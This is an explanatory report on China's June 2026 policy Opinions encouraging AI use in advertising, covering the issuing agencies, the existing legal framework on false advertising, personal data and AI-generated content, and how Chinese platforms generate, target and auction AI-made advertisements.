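# China's June 2026 policy on artificial intelligence in advertising

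## What was issued in June 2026, and by whom

In June 2026, six Chinese government agencies published the Opinions (关于大力促进新时代广告产业高质量发展的意见, roughly "Opinions on Strongly Promoting the Advertising Industry's High-Quality Development in the New Era"), a policy document containing 22 measures. The agencies want advertising companies to use more AI, both to make advertisements and to choose who sees them, and offer help with research funding, data and computing power. They also want regulators to act more firmly against illegal AI-generated advertisements. Much of the rest is ordinary industrial policy on regional clusters, brand building, exports and training.

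### The six agencies

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR, 市场监管总局), which polices advertising in China and also promotes the industry, leads the group. Under measure 22, market regulators take the lead, and the other departments add advertising to their own coordination agendas. Each of the six departments controls something that advertisers using AI depend on or must take into account. The full text is in 中新网's *事关广告产业高质量发展 六部门提出六大举措* (2026), a China News Service report that credits SAMR's website.

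| Agency | What it controls that bears on AI advertising |
|---|---|
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Enforces the Advertising Law, monitors advertisements, writes the rules on internet advertising, guides the industry's growth |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Drafts the national five-year plans and steers public investment, including investment in computing centres |
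| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates online content, recommendation algorithms, generative AI services open to the public, and transfers of personal data abroad |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Licenses telecom and internet businesses, supervises apps, runs industrial policy for AI and compute |
| National Radio and Television Administration | Supervises radio, television and online video, including the advertisements that run there |
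| National Data Administration | Sets policy on data as an economic resource, including the datasets that companies use to train AI |

The Ministry of Finance did not sign the policy. That fits measure 20, which directs companies to existing culture and technology funds and creates no fund for advertising. The Ministry of Public Security, which investigates criminal fraud, did not sign either.

### When the agencies issued it

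Reports disagree about the date. The earliest is *六部门发文促进新时代广告产业高质量发展* (2026), an 8 June dispatch by the state news agency 新华社 (Xinhua). Xinhua learned from SAMR that day that the agencies had "recently" issued the document. The dispatch covers specific measures, including the use of compute for making and placing advertisements, so the text was finished by then.

Most other accounts date from 23 June, when SAMR held a press conference on advertising and the 22 measures appeared widely in the Chinese press. The China News Service wrote that day only that the agencies had recently issued the document. 东方财富网's *六部门力促广告业发展 打造千亿元级产业集群* (2026), a reprint from the Economic Information Daily, says they released it to the public on 23 June. Two English-language accounts give the same date: GALA's *New Chinese Policy Encourages AI in Advertising*, from an international network of advertising lawyers,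 and Trivium China's *China’s ad industry to get an AI boost* (2026), from a policy consultancy. This cannot be the date of issue, because the Xinhua dispatch shows that the agencies had issued the Opinions by 8 June at the latest. They publicised them on 23 June.

The exact day of signing is unknown. The China News Service copy of the Opinions has no signing date or document number, and neither appears in the press reports or in the lawyers' and consultants' notes. A SAMR document normally carries a number that identifies the issuing office, the year and the place in the series. For example, SAMR's notice on unfair competition, *关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国反不正当竞争法》的通知* (2026), is number 40 of 2026 in its series. SAMR had promised a document with exactly the same title as the Opinions in its advertising work plan for 2025, *2025年全国广告监管工作要点* (2025).

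### What rank "opinions" have

In Chinese government usage, an "opinion" (意见) is a standard type of official document in which one or more public bodies set out aims and divide the work of reaching them. It ranks low among the instruments that Chinese authorities use.

Chinese laws, such as the Advertising Law, rank below only the constitution. The National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee passes them. Next come administrative regulations, which the State Council (the cabinet) issues, followed by departmental rules, which individual ministries and agencies write to fill in the detail. One example of a departmental rule is the Internet Advertising Measures (*互联网广告管理办法*), which SAMR (市场监管总局) published as its Order No. 72 on 25 February 2023 and which took effect on 1 May that year. Its first article cites the laws it is based on, including the Advertising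 Law and the E-Commerce Law. Policy documents such as notices and opinions rank below all of these.

Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, the Opinions cannot create penalties because they rank below laws, regulations and rules. Even a departmental rule can add only warnings, public criticism and fines up to a limit, and only where no law or regulation yet covers the matter. Only a law can create a crime. The test for whether a misleading AI-generated video broke the Advertising Law was therefore the same in July 2026 as in May. An inspector who wants to fine a company for such a video must rely on an article of a law, regulation or rule, not on measure 16 of the Opinions, which concerns illegal AI-generated advertisements. A company that ignores the encouragement to use AI and keeps making its advertisements by hand faces no penalty. To impose a new duty, the agencies have to write or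 amend a binding rule, and in measure 15 they announce plans to do that for some fields, including drug advertising.

GALA accordingly calls the Opinions a "non-binding policy opinion" and adds that they soften none of China's existing rules on algorithms, generative AI or the labelling of AI content. That is the right reading for companies, but government officials treat such a document as instructions to carry out. For example, 甘肃省人民政府办公厅's *关于促进广告产业发展的意见* (2025), Gansu province's own opinions on advertising, includes a paragraph on helping traditional media companies adopt AI-generated content. After that paragraph, the provincial government assigns the task to the market regulator, the propaganda department, the science and technology department and the broadcasting bureau, and tells every city and prefecture to carry it out.

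National opinions work in a similar way, through three channels:

- Budgets. An office that hands out technology or culture grants can point to the Opinions when it accepts an advertising company's application.
- Local plans. In August 2026 Shanghai's market regulator issued 上海市市场监管局's *上海市推进广告业扩能提质三年行动计划（2026—2028年）* (2026), a three-year plan to lift the city's advertising industry above 480 billion yuan by 2028. The regulator gives "the state's overall arrangements" for advertising as part of the plan's basis, a phrase that covers the Opinions without naming them.
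- Enforcement. Local regulators have far more advertisements in front of them than they can check, so a national list of priorities influences which ones they open a file on, even though the offence and the fine come from elsewhere.

The strength of these effects depends on what each office does next. The 22 measures rely heavily on verbs such as "support", "encourage" and "guide", which leave local officials much freedom to do little.

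### Advertiser, agent, publisher, platform

The Advertising Law, which is binding, classifies those who break the rules by role. The advertiser (广告主) wants to sell a product or service, the agent (广告经营者) designs, makes or places the advertisement for the advertiser, and the publisher (广告发布者) carries it to the public. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

The internet complicated this scheme because a website or app may only host what others post. The 2023 Internet Advertising Measures therefore treat the "internet information service provider", or platform, separately. Under Article 4, a business that only provides an information service has a platform's duties. If it designs, makes, places or publishes advertisements, it also has the duties of an agent or publisher.

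If a skin-care company hires a studio to produce a video with an AI model and pays a short-video app to show it, the company is the advertiser, the studio is the agent and the app is the publisher. If the company instead uploads the video to its own account on the app, it is publishing its own advertisement, and the app may be only a platform. The app's role is harder to classify when it supplies an AI tool that turns a product photograph into a finished video, because it then also helps make the advertisement. The developer of the underlying AI model has no role of its own in this scheme but is covered by China's separate AI rules.

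### The size of the industry

Chinese advertising revenue was 2,050.21 billion yuan in 2025, up 32.6% from a year earlier and above two trillion for the first time. 新京报 (the Beijing News) gave the figure in *监管部门“组合拳”整治“文字游戏”式广告* (2026), its account of the 23 June press conference, but SAMR had first announced it on 7 April. The 2024 total was 1,546.41 billion yuan, up 17.9%, 刘 reported for the China News Service in April 2025. 林 (2026) ranks the market second in the world in the People's Daily article *广告产业年收入首次突破2万亿元 六部门联合出台意见促进广告产业高质量发展*.

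Some reports give China's 2025 advertising revenue as 2.051 trillion yuan, which is a rounding error. GMT8 Press' *In 2025, China's advertising industry revenue exceeded 2 trillion yuan* (2026) makes a larger error by translating SAMR's figure of 20,502.1亿 as "20,502.1 billion". The unit 亿 means a hundred million, so the translated figure is ten times too high.

The total covers only public institutions (state-owned broadcasters, newspapers and magazines) and companies above a size threshold. Under 市场监管总局's statistical rules, *广告业统计调查制度* (2023), which were valid until April 2026, all of these institutions and companies report every year, while SAMR follows smaller companies only through a sample of at least 30,000. The fully counted group had 17,660 members at the end of 2020, according to the national advertising plan for 2021 to 2025, *“十四五”广告产业发展规划*.

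Revenue is defined broadly and includes design, production, agency work, publication and related services such as measuring an advertisement's effect. A platform that sells traffic or promotion has to include the income even if its invoices call it an "information service fee". The total adds up revenue at every stage, so the same yuan can be counted twice, once when an agency receives it from the advertiser and again when the agency passes it on to a platform. The total is therefore not the amount that Chinese companies spent on advertising. The 32.6% growth rate is high for a year in which the economy as a whole grew by 5.0%, and part of it may reflect a longer list of companies, because local regulators search for newly qualifying companies each year and add them.

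By the end of 2025, the internet accounted for 89.1% of revenue from carrying advertisements, up from 86.5% in 2024, according to the Xinhua report *广告产业“十五五”规划发布 明确六个发展目标* (戴 and 赵, 2026).

### Why SAMR wanted a policy

According to the Economic Information Daily on 24 June, SAMR justified the Opinions by citing three weaknesses in this fast-growing industry: development is uneven between regions, there is too little variety among firms, and advertising could do more for the "real economy", the official term for businesses that produce and sell ordinary goods and services. The policy was meant to improve coordination between agencies and add to existing support. The weaknesses cited do not include AI or deception; the Opinions present AI as a means of upgrading the industry and address illegal AI-generated advertisements under the separate heading of a clean market.

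Figures support the regional complaint. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong together took about 70% of national advertising revenue in the year covered by 市场监管总局's *中国广告业发展指数报告（2021年度）* (2022). Shanghai alone earned 410.8 billion yuan in 2025, according to 上海市市场监管局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0676号代表建议的答复* (2026). That was a fifth of the national total, but Shanghai's share must have fallen from roughly 24% the year before, because its revenue grew by only 12.8%, far more slowly than the country's. The number of provinces with more than 10 billion yuan in advertising revenue meanwhile rose from 15 to 19, according to 环球网's *《中国广告业发展指数报告(2026)》发布* (2026). The regional gap was still wide when the agencies wrote the Opinions, though it may already have been narrowing.

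SAMR's wording on variety among firms is vague, but the industry is top-heavy. Of the 17,660 institutions and companies in the 2020 count, 131 had advertising revenue of a billion yuan or more. At the June press conference, Gu Baozhong, an official in SAMR's advertising department, described large companies, especially internet platforms, as the core of the industry, with small firms providing jobs and serving the many minor customers. The concern with industry structure extends to AI because the platforms own the data and the compute. In measure 4, the agencies encourage them to share technology and processing power with smaller advertising companies.

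The third complaint is the hardest to test because SAMR did not specify how much advertising should do for manufacturers, farmers or shops. SAMR also said in its 23 June index report that advertising's contribution to the real economy had kept growing.

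## The advertising and AI rules in force by the end of 2024

Since the Opinions cannot create penalties, an inspector who finds a deceptive AI-generated advertisement has to apply older rules. Six mattered most at the end of 2024. Two are laws, the Advertising Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and four are departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for text, sound, images and video that software generates or alters), internet advertising and generative AI. All six still applied when the agencies issued the Opinions, but none deals specifically with AI-generated advertisements.

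### The Advertising Law

The legislature passed the Advertising Law (广告法) in 1994, rewrote it in 2015 and amended it in 2018 and 2021. China Justice Observer's *Advertising Law of China (2021)* (2021), an entry in a legal database, lists the version of 29 April 2021 as the latest. Sabio's *Advertising Law of the People’s Republic of China (Amended in 2021)*, an English translation updated in March 2026, has the same version. The law does not mention AI. Article 44 applies the whole law to internet advertising, so a claim written by a language model has to meet the same tests as one written by a copywriter.

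Under Article 28, an advertisement is false if it deceives or misleads consumers with false or misleading content. The article lists four typical cases and a catch-all:

- The product or service does not exist.
- The facts given about it, such as ingredients, price, sales or awards, are wrong in a way that substantially affects the decision to buy.
- The advertisement relies on research, statistics or quotations that are false, forged or impossible to verify.
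- It claims effects that the product does not have.

The definition's provision on unverifiable evidence matters most for AI, because language models sometimes produce plausible statistics with no source. If a model writes "94% of users saw results" and no study exists, the company that publishes the line has published a false advertisement under the definition, even if it did not intend to deceive.

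Article 9 bans "national level", "highest level", "best" and similar expressions, even when they are true. The rules on health claims depend on the type of product. Advertisements for medical treatment, medicines and medical devices may not guarantee that a product works or is safe, give a cure rate, or use an endorser (Article 16). Similar limits apply to health food (Article 18). For everything else, including cosmetics, advertisers may not mention treating disease or use language that could make people mistake the product for a medicine (Article 17). Officials must review advertisements for medicines, devices and health food before publication (Article 46), but the law does not require this for ordinary cosmetics.

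An endorser (代言人) is a person or organisation, other than the advertiser, that recommends a product using its own name or image. Endorsers may not recommend something they have never used (Article 38). Anyone punished by a regulator for endorsing a false advertisement may not endorse anything for three years.

The fines depend mainly on the advertising fee, meaning what the advertiser paid for the advertisement.

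| Violation | Basic fine on the advertiser | Agent and publisher |
|---|---|---|
| False advertisement (Articles 28, 55) | 3 to 5 times the fee, or 200,000 to 1 million yuan if the fee is unclear or very low | Same scale, plus loss of the fee, if they knew or should have known |
| "Best" and other banned content (Articles 9, 57) | 200,000 to 1 million yuan | Same amount, plus loss of the fee, with no test of knowledge |
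| Illegal health claims (Articles 16 to 18, 58) | 1 to 3 times the fee, or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan | Same scale, plus loss of the fee, if they knew or should have known |
| Inaccurate or unsourced data (Articles 11, 59) | Up to 100,000 yuan | Up to 100,000 yuan if they knew or should have known |
| Failure to check an advertisement (Articles 34, 60) | None | Up to 50,000 yuan |

In serious cases, or after repeated violations within two years, the fine for a false advertisement rises to 5 to 10 times the advertising fee, or 1 to 2 million yuan. The regulator can also revoke the business licence, and the worst cases are crimes. The fixed minimum fine for banned wording is harsh on small sellers. A shop that lets an AI tool write "best" in a product caption faces, on paper, a fine of at least 200,000 yuan, which is more than it might pay for a misleading health claim.

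Advertisers are responsible for the truth of their advertisements (Article 4). Agents and publishers must check the supporting documents and the content, and may not handle an advertisement if the two do not match (Article 34). An endorser who recommends a product they have not used, or one whose advertising they should have known was false, loses the income from the endorsement and pays a fine of one to two times that amount (Article 61). Platforms that only host content must stop advertisements they know or should know are illegal (Article 45). The penalty for failing to do so is comparatively light, at one to three times the illegal income, or 10,000 to 50,000 yuan if that income is below 50,000 yuan (Article 63).

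The rules on compensating consumers are stricter than those on fines. Under Article 56, if a false advertisement concerns a product that affects life or health, the agent, publisher and endorser are jointly liable with the advertiser even if they did not know it was false, and a consumer can claim the whole loss from any of them. For other products, they are jointly liable only if they knew or should have known. An agent or publisher that cannot identify the advertiser must compensate the consumer first.

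### Personal data and recommendation algorithms

The Advertising Law mainly governs content and offers little to people who object to how they were targeted. Targeting falls under the Personal Information Protection Law (个人信息保护法), which the legislature adopted on 20 August 2021 and which took effect on 1 November that year, according to the official gazette. It covers any recorded information about an identified or identifiable person, except anonymised data, so it includes a browsing history linked to an account or a phone. The law also applies to some processing abroad, for example when a foreign company analyses the behaviour of people in China, according to the English text in China Daily's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

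Article 13 lists the legal grounds on which companies may use personal information, including consent and the performance of a contract. It has no equivalent of the "legitimate interests" ground that many advertisers use in Europe, and in practice targeted advertising depends mostly on consent. Consent must be informed, voluntary and explicit (Article 14), and users can withdraw it (Article 15). A company may not deny service to users who refuse consent unless it needs the data to provide the service (Article 16). Sensitive information, which includes medical and financial data, requires separate consent. JURIST's *China passes law to protect personal data privacy* (2021) mentions both kinds of data, but as examples of personal information in general.

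Article 24 covers automated decisions, in which software assesses people's habits, interests or finances and acts on the result. A company that markets this way must let people opt out by offering either an option not based on personal characteristics or a convenient way to refuse, in the wording of Prighter's *Chapter II (Art. 13 - 37)*. The same article forbids unreasonable price differences between customers. People can also reject decisions made by software alone if those decisions significantly affect them, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*. Showing someone one skin-cream video rather than another is unlikely to count as a significant effect.

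The fines in this law can be far larger than those in the Advertising Law. Under Article 66, a company that refuses to correct a violation pays up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the maximum is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and regulators can also fine the managers responsible.

The algorithm provisions (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定) apply the same ideas to feeds and search results. The Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and SAMR issued them jointly, effective 1 March 2022. The duties fall on the service that runs the algorithm, normally the platform, not the advertiser. The service must tell users that it uses recommendation algorithms and publish the basic principles (Article 16). It must also let users turn personalisation off and select or delete the tags that describe them (Article 17), which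 goes further than the data law. Regulators can issue a warning and order a correction. If the platform refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 31). The fine is trivial for a large app, so the suspension is the more serious threat.

The State Council issued the Network Data Security Regulations (网络数据安全管理条例, 2024) in September 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025. They raised the legal rank of some of these duties by putting them in an administrative regulation, including the duty of platforms that push information automatically to provide an easily accessible off switch. The Opinions also call for better protection of advertising data.

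### Deep synthesis

The Cyberspace Administration and two ministries issued the deep synthesis provisions (互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定, 2022), which took effect on 10 January 2023. The provisions cover generated text, cloned voices, swapped or invented faces, and digital characters, which make up most of an AI-generated advertisement.

The provisions distinguish between the service provider, the company that supplies the underlying technology, and the user. In an advertising studio's case the studio is the user and the operator of the AI video tool is the provider. Most duties fall on the provider:

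- Check users' real identities before letting them publish (Article 9).
- Review what users put in and what comes out, by software or by hand (Article 10).
- Where the tool can edit faces or voices, prompt the user to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent (Article 14).
- Add a mark that does not interfere with use, and keep logs (Article 16).
- Add a conspicuous label where generated speech, faces, text or scenes could confuse the public (Article 17).

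Users have fewer duties. They may not use the technology to make or spread illegal content (Article 6), and nobody may delete, alter or hide the marks by technical means (Article 18).

The provisions are weakest on enforcement. Article 22 sets no fines of its own. It refers regulators to "relevant laws and administrative regulations" and names only providers and technology suppliers. A studio that crops out a label breaks Article 18, but the provisions attach no penalty unless this is also a public-order offence or a crime. Otherwise, an inspector would have to find a penalty elsewhere, most likely in the Advertising Law.

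### The Internet Advertising Measures

The Internet Advertising Measures apply the Advertising Law to websites and apps. Tobacco Control Laws' *Order No. 72 on Measures for the Administration of Internet Advertisements* (2023), a health-law database entry, lists them as still in effect in December 2025. The Measures do not mention generative AI, but several articles affect how advertisers can use it.

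Under Article 7, once officials have approved an advertisement for a medicine, medical device or health food, nobody may cut, splice or modify it without a new review. AI tools can produce hundreds of versions of one video and test which sells best, but for these products every version with changed content needs its own approval. Publishing an unapproved version brings the fines for illegal health claims.

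Article 9 requires a publisher to clearly mark a video as an advertisement (广告) if it promotes a product through shared knowledge, personal experience or a product test and includes a shopping link. The maximum fine is 100,000 yuan.

Article 15 adds to the data law's rules on automated marketing. It requires anyone who publishes advertisements by algorithmic recommendation to keep the algorithm's relevant rules and the placement records in the advertising file. Agents and publishers must keep their files for at least three years after publication ends (Article 14). An inspector can therefore ask who saw a video and why the software selected them. The fine for not keeping this record is at most 50,000 yuan, so a company may prefer the fine to keeping records that show a violation.

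Platforms must monitor the advertisements that users post, act against illegal ones, keep records and hand over evidence on request (Article 16). They may not obstruct SAMR's monitoring, and records from that monitoring can serve as evidence (Article 22). Breaches of the record-keeping and cooperation duties carry fines of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan where no higher law applies (Article 29).

A platform faces much heavier fines if it counts as a publisher. SAMR's *互联网广告可识别性执法指南* (2024), an enforcement guide on making advertisements recognisable, treats a user who posts an advertisement as its publisher. The guide also deals with platforms that change the natural ranking, influence how content is displayed or attach shopping links, by hand or by algorithm. Shanghai's market regulator repeated this list in *关于促进互联网平台广告规范健康发展的指导意见* (2025) and concluded that such a platform also bears a publisher's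 responsibility if the result is an advertisement. Read broadly, that could cover much of what recommendation systems do.

### Generative AI services

The interim measures on generative AI (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法) took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration issued them with six other agencies, but SAMR was not one of them. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China, including services offered through another company's software (Articles 2 and 22).

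The provider has the responsibilities of a "producer of online information content" (Article 9), a status that Chinese internet rules otherwise give to people and organisations that make and post material. It must label images and video under the deep synthesis provisions (Article 12). When it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, restrict their access or stop serving them (Article 14). Article 4 requires both providers and users to respect other people's rights, including rights to their likeness.

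Penalties come from other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where none applies, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious (Article 21). An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, passed on 28 October 2025 and in effect from 1 January 2026, changed the sanctions available against AI providers without changing the measures. It strengthened legal liability and added a clause on AI, Xinhua reported.

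The measures do not apply to a company that uses generative AI internally and offers no service to the public (Article 2). For example, an advertising agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers must still obey the Advertising Law, but it has no duty under the measures to label what it makes.

### A skin-cream video under all six

Suppose the skin-care company from the earlier example sells an ordinary moisturiser. A studio uses a public AI video service to create a man in a white coat who calls himself a dermatologist and promises that the cream cures eczema. An app is paid to show the video, with a shopping link, to people who have been reading about eczema. The video has no "advertisement" mark and no sign that the doctor is artificial. The company's advertising fee is 300,000 yuan.

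| Feature | Rule | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a cure | Advertising Law, Articles 17 and 28 | Company; studio and app if they knew or should have known |
| Invented dermatologist | Advertising Law, Article 28 | The same three |
| No "advertisement" mark | Advertising Law, Article 14; Internet Advertising Measures, Article 9 | App, as publisher |
| No sign that the doctor is artificial | Deep synthesis provisions, Article 17; generative AI measures, Article 12 | Operator of the video service |
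| Use of browsing history without valid consent | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 13 | App, and the company if it supplied data |
| No way to turn off targeting | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24; algorithm provisions, Article 17 | App |
| No record of the targeting | Internet Advertising Measures, Article 15 | Company, studio or app, depending on who had to keep the file |

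The promise to cure eczema is the easiest part of the advertisement to punish. A cosmetic advertisement may not mention treating disease even if the product works, so an inspector does not have to test the cream. The fine under Article 58 would be 300,000 to 900,000 yuan. If the inspector can also show that the cream does not cure eczema, the advertisement is false and the fine would be 900,000 to 1.5 million yuan. The regulator cannot impose both fines, because the Administrative Penalty Law allows only one fine for the same act, under the provision with the higher fine.

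The studio could hardly argue that it did not know the video was illegal, since that is plain from the script. The app must check the content before publishing it. If the app had only hosted the video on the company's own account, it would face just the lighter platform penalty, unless its own promotion of the video made it a publisher too.

The doctor is harder to classify. Draft guidance from Xiamen's market regulator in 2022 counted a product recommendation as an endorsement if the figure making it appeared with a name or profession. But the Advertising Law defines an endorser as a person or an organisation, and software created the doctor. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in 中国妇女网's *AI医生形象带货卖药 责任谁来担* (2026) that a wholly fictional digital human cannot endorse anything, because it cannot try the product. Li Huaisheng of the China University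 of Political Science and Law argues that an advertisement may be false if its digital human claims a personal experience only a real person could have. Li's approach is more useful to an inspector, who can fine the company under Article 28 without first deciding whether the doctor is an endorser, although there is no one to pay the fine meant for endorsers.

The Advertising Law has no general ban on images of medical staff in commercial advertising, although 中国妇女网 reports one. The law bars endorsers from advertisements for medicines and medical devices, and restricts recommendations by professionals in a few other fields, such as education and investment. The objection to showing a white coat in a cosmetics advertisement is that it is deceptive.

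If the face belonged to a real dermatologist, the company or studio would also need that doctor's written consent (Advertising Law, Article 33). Without it, the doctor could sue (Article 68). The video service would have to prompt the studio to obtain the doctor's separate consent.

An app may show users skin-care advertisements based on what they read if they gave valid consent and can switch the targeting off. However, a tag such as "interested in eczema treatment" comes close to medical information, for which the app would need separate consent. Platforms have an interest in treating such a tag as a shopping preference, but this becomes harder to defend the more accurately the tag identifies people with the disease.

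A buyer has the simplest case if the cream damages their skin. A court would probably treat a cream sold as an eczema cure as a product that affects health. The buyer could then claim the full loss from the company, the studio or the app without proving what the studio or the app knew.

### How viewers were supposed to know

At the end of 2024, viewers had a clear right to know that they were watching an advertisement, but a much weaker right to know that AI had made it. The duty to label lay with the provider of the AI tool, which loses control of the video once a studio downloads and edits it. This duty applied only where the public might be confused, and the provisions required a label in a "reasonable position" without specifying its wording, size or duration. No rule required the advertiser to tell viewers that the doctor was artificial. A studio with its own model could argue that it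 had nothing to label because it provided no service. The 2025 labelling measures addressed part of this problem by requiring both visible and metadata labels (AGORA, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025).

Zhi told 中国妇女网 that labelling removes only the liability for failing to label, and that responsibility for a false advertisement or a fake product remains.

### Who is liable when the tool writes the claim

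AI tools can add advertising claims that nobody requested. When 中国妇女网 asked a commercial app for a video of a medical worker selling a medicinal plaster, the app produced a figure in medical clothing who called the plaster's effect outstanding, although the prompt as reported included nothing about how well it worked.

The company that publishes such a video is responsible for the truth of its advertisements, whoever or whatever wrote them. It has one possible defence, because the Administrative Penalty Law exempts a party from punishment if it can prove it was not at fault. This defence should fail if the company published the text without reading it, since checking was its job. It is stronger if the company checked carefully but missed a subtle false statement in one of a thousand automatically generated versions. The rules do not specify how much checking is enough.

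The status of the tool's operator is less clear, because it counts as an agent only if it works on commission. A studio contracted to make one video plainly does, while a general chatbot that a shopkeeper uses to write a caption probably does not. An app that sells "one-click" sales videos by weekly subscription falls between them. As an agent, the app's operator would risk fines of several times the advertising fee and, for health products, joint liability to consumers. If it is only an AI provider, it has content duties under the 2023 measures but faces no fine designed for false advertising. Li proposes giving makers of digital humans a duty to review content alongside publishers. This is sensible for the subscription app, but it is a scholar's opinion and not settled law.

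Chinese courts had little chance to resolve this. In its AI digest for January 2026, the law firm Merits & Tree listed what it called the country's first tort suit over a generative AI "hallucination", meaning false output presented as fact. Regulators were also still writing rules, and in April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on digital humans for comment, according to a list of new rules from the law firm Han Kun.

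Liu Hui, a senior official in SAMR's advertising department, said in November 2026 that the existing rules fit new kinds of advertising less and less well, according to *应对AI广告新挑战！市场监管总局将出台一批“小快灵”合规指引* (戴, 2026). Liu named three regulations under revision, which cover advertising in general, medicines and health products, and public-interest advertising. Liu also named guides in preparation on outdoor, vulgar and livestream advertising. None of these regulations or guides is mainly about AI-generated advertisements.

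## How AI makes and places advertisements on Chinese platforms

The Opinions promote "digital intelligent advertising" (数智广告), meaning advertising built on big data combined with AI. Shopping sites and video apps use one set of software to make advertisements and another to choose who sees them. The second relied on machine learning long before people used chatbots to write slogans. Platforms have now connected the two, so users' clicks influence which pictures and words the software produces next.

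The Tencent Research Institute's report *从「千人一面」到「一人千面」* (2025) describes the process in detail. Its title roughly means "from one face for a thousand people to a thousand faces for one person". Tencent sells advertising, its advertising division co-produced the report, and staff of Kuaishou, a rival short-video platform, advised on it. The report's explanations of how the systems work mostly agree with engineers' papers. The performance figures are the companies' own, and some are inconsistent with each other.

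### Collecting data on behaviour

A platform records what each user searches for, watches, clicks and buys, subject to the consent and opt-out rules in the data law. It also records circumstances such as the time, place and device. Sellers add their own data. Kidswant (孩子王), a chain of baby-goods shops, has more than 1,500 tags describing its customers and over 700 models that predict what they will need at different stages, according to Tencent's researchers.

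Each time a platform shows an advertisement, it records who saw it and whether they clicked. Purchases are much rarer than clicks. If 2% of viewers click and 5% of those buy, a thousand views give the platform's software twenty clicks to learn from but only one sale. The software therefore learns to predict clicks long before it can predict sales.

### Making many versions

A seller typically supplies a photograph of the product and some facts about it. A language model writes titles and selling points, an image model generates a new background around the product, and a video tool can add a script and an artificial presenter. Tencent's tool Miaosi (妙思) offered more than 3,000 such presenters in 2025.

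Ten titles, ten images and ten descriptions give a thousand possible combinations. In the search advertising system described in *Interactor* (2026), a paper on software that writes advertisement descriptions, a single advertisement can have thousands of combinations. The system picks the most promising one for each user before the advertisement competes with those of other companies.

Low production costs make this possible. The Tencent Research Institute reports an internal Kuaishou estimate that AI cut the cost of a shopping video from several hundred yuan to 0.47 yuan, a fall of more than 99%. In the same passage, the institute gives a saving of 60% to 70% "or even more" for short-video material, and efficiency gains of thousands or tens of thousands of times. These estimates probably measure different things. The 0.47 yuan seems to cover one run of the model, not the work of staff who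 prepare the product information, check the result and throw away the failures.

Software does most of the work of making and placing advertisements before the user arrives. *HLLM-Creator* (2025), which describes a system for search advertisements on Douyin (the Chinese sister app of TikTok), reports that writing personalised titles while a user waits is impractical. The system instead works through all active campaigns in cycles of about five hours, stores the titles that pass its checks, and chooses among them when someone searches. The system in *Interactor* writes some titles in real time, but only for high-value traffic. By November 2026 Kuaishou's software could generate new material when the existing stock did not cover a user's interests, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026), a business news report on the company's results.

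Tencent's researchers wrote in 2025 that AI systems could generate and place millions of personalised advertisements a second. Given the Douyin paper from the same year, that rate is hard to believe for generating advertisements, but plausible for choosing among stored versions. Either way, as Tencent's researchers note, an inspector has difficulty proving what a consumer saw if each user sees something different and the platform keeps no copy.

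### Choosing candidates and predicting the response

When a user opens a page, the platform has a fraction of a second to choose an advertisement. Tencent's researchers give the example of a billion users and a million advertisements, which they say makes 10^16 possible matches, though the correct figure is 10^15. Platforms narrow the choice in stages instead of evaluating every match. A retrieval step cuts millions of advertisements to tens of thousands, a fast model reduces those further, and a slower, more accurate model estimates how the user would respond to each remaining advertisement.

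Advertising systems used to retrieve advertisements by keywords and tags. In the newer method, a language model uses a person's recent searches and viewing to write a short description of what they seem to want, and the system looks for advertisements with a similar meaning. Tencent's researchers attribute improvements of 5% or more to this method but do not specify what improved.

Kuaishou also uses a generative model to place advertisements. The model generates codes, rather than pictures or text, to identify advertisements in the library. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a version with 160 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has. It returns results in under a tenth of a second on a platform with more than 400 million users.

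The last models in the funnel estimate two probabilities: that the user will click, and that the user will buy after clicking.

### The auction for the slot

Advertisers who want sales can offer an amount for each sale. The platform has to fill the slot before any sale has happened, so it converts each offer into the money it expects to earn:

**expected revenue per thousand views = 1000 × predicted click rate × predicted purchase rate after a click × bid**

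*Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026), a paper on shopping sites such as eBay, describes ranking by expected revenue as typical. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) similarly values a view by multiplying the click-through rate, the conversion rate and the value of a sale. Some systems also consider expected revenue earlier, when they retrieve candidate advertisements. Calculating exact revenue takes too long at that stage, so the model in *Bidding-Aware Retrieval for Multi-Stage Consistency in Online Advertising* (2025) learns only which of two advertisements should rank higher.

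Suppose the skin-cream company bids 40 yuan per sale, and the platform predicts that 2% of viewers will click and 5% of those will buy. A thousand views should then bring twenty clicks and one sale, which gives the advertisement a score of 40 yuan. A rival's advertisement scores 45 yuan and takes the slot. The company then uses an AI tool to make a new image, and the predicted click rate rises to 2.4%. This raises its score to 48 yuan, so it wins the slot with the same bid and the same product.

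| Advertisement | Click rate | Purchase rate after a click | Bid per sale | Expected revenue per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2% | 5% | 40 yuan | 40 yuan |
| Rival | | | | 45 yuan |
| New AI-made image | 2.4% | 5% | 40 yuan | 48 yuan |
| Exaggerated image | 3% | 4.5% | 40 yuan | 54 yuan |

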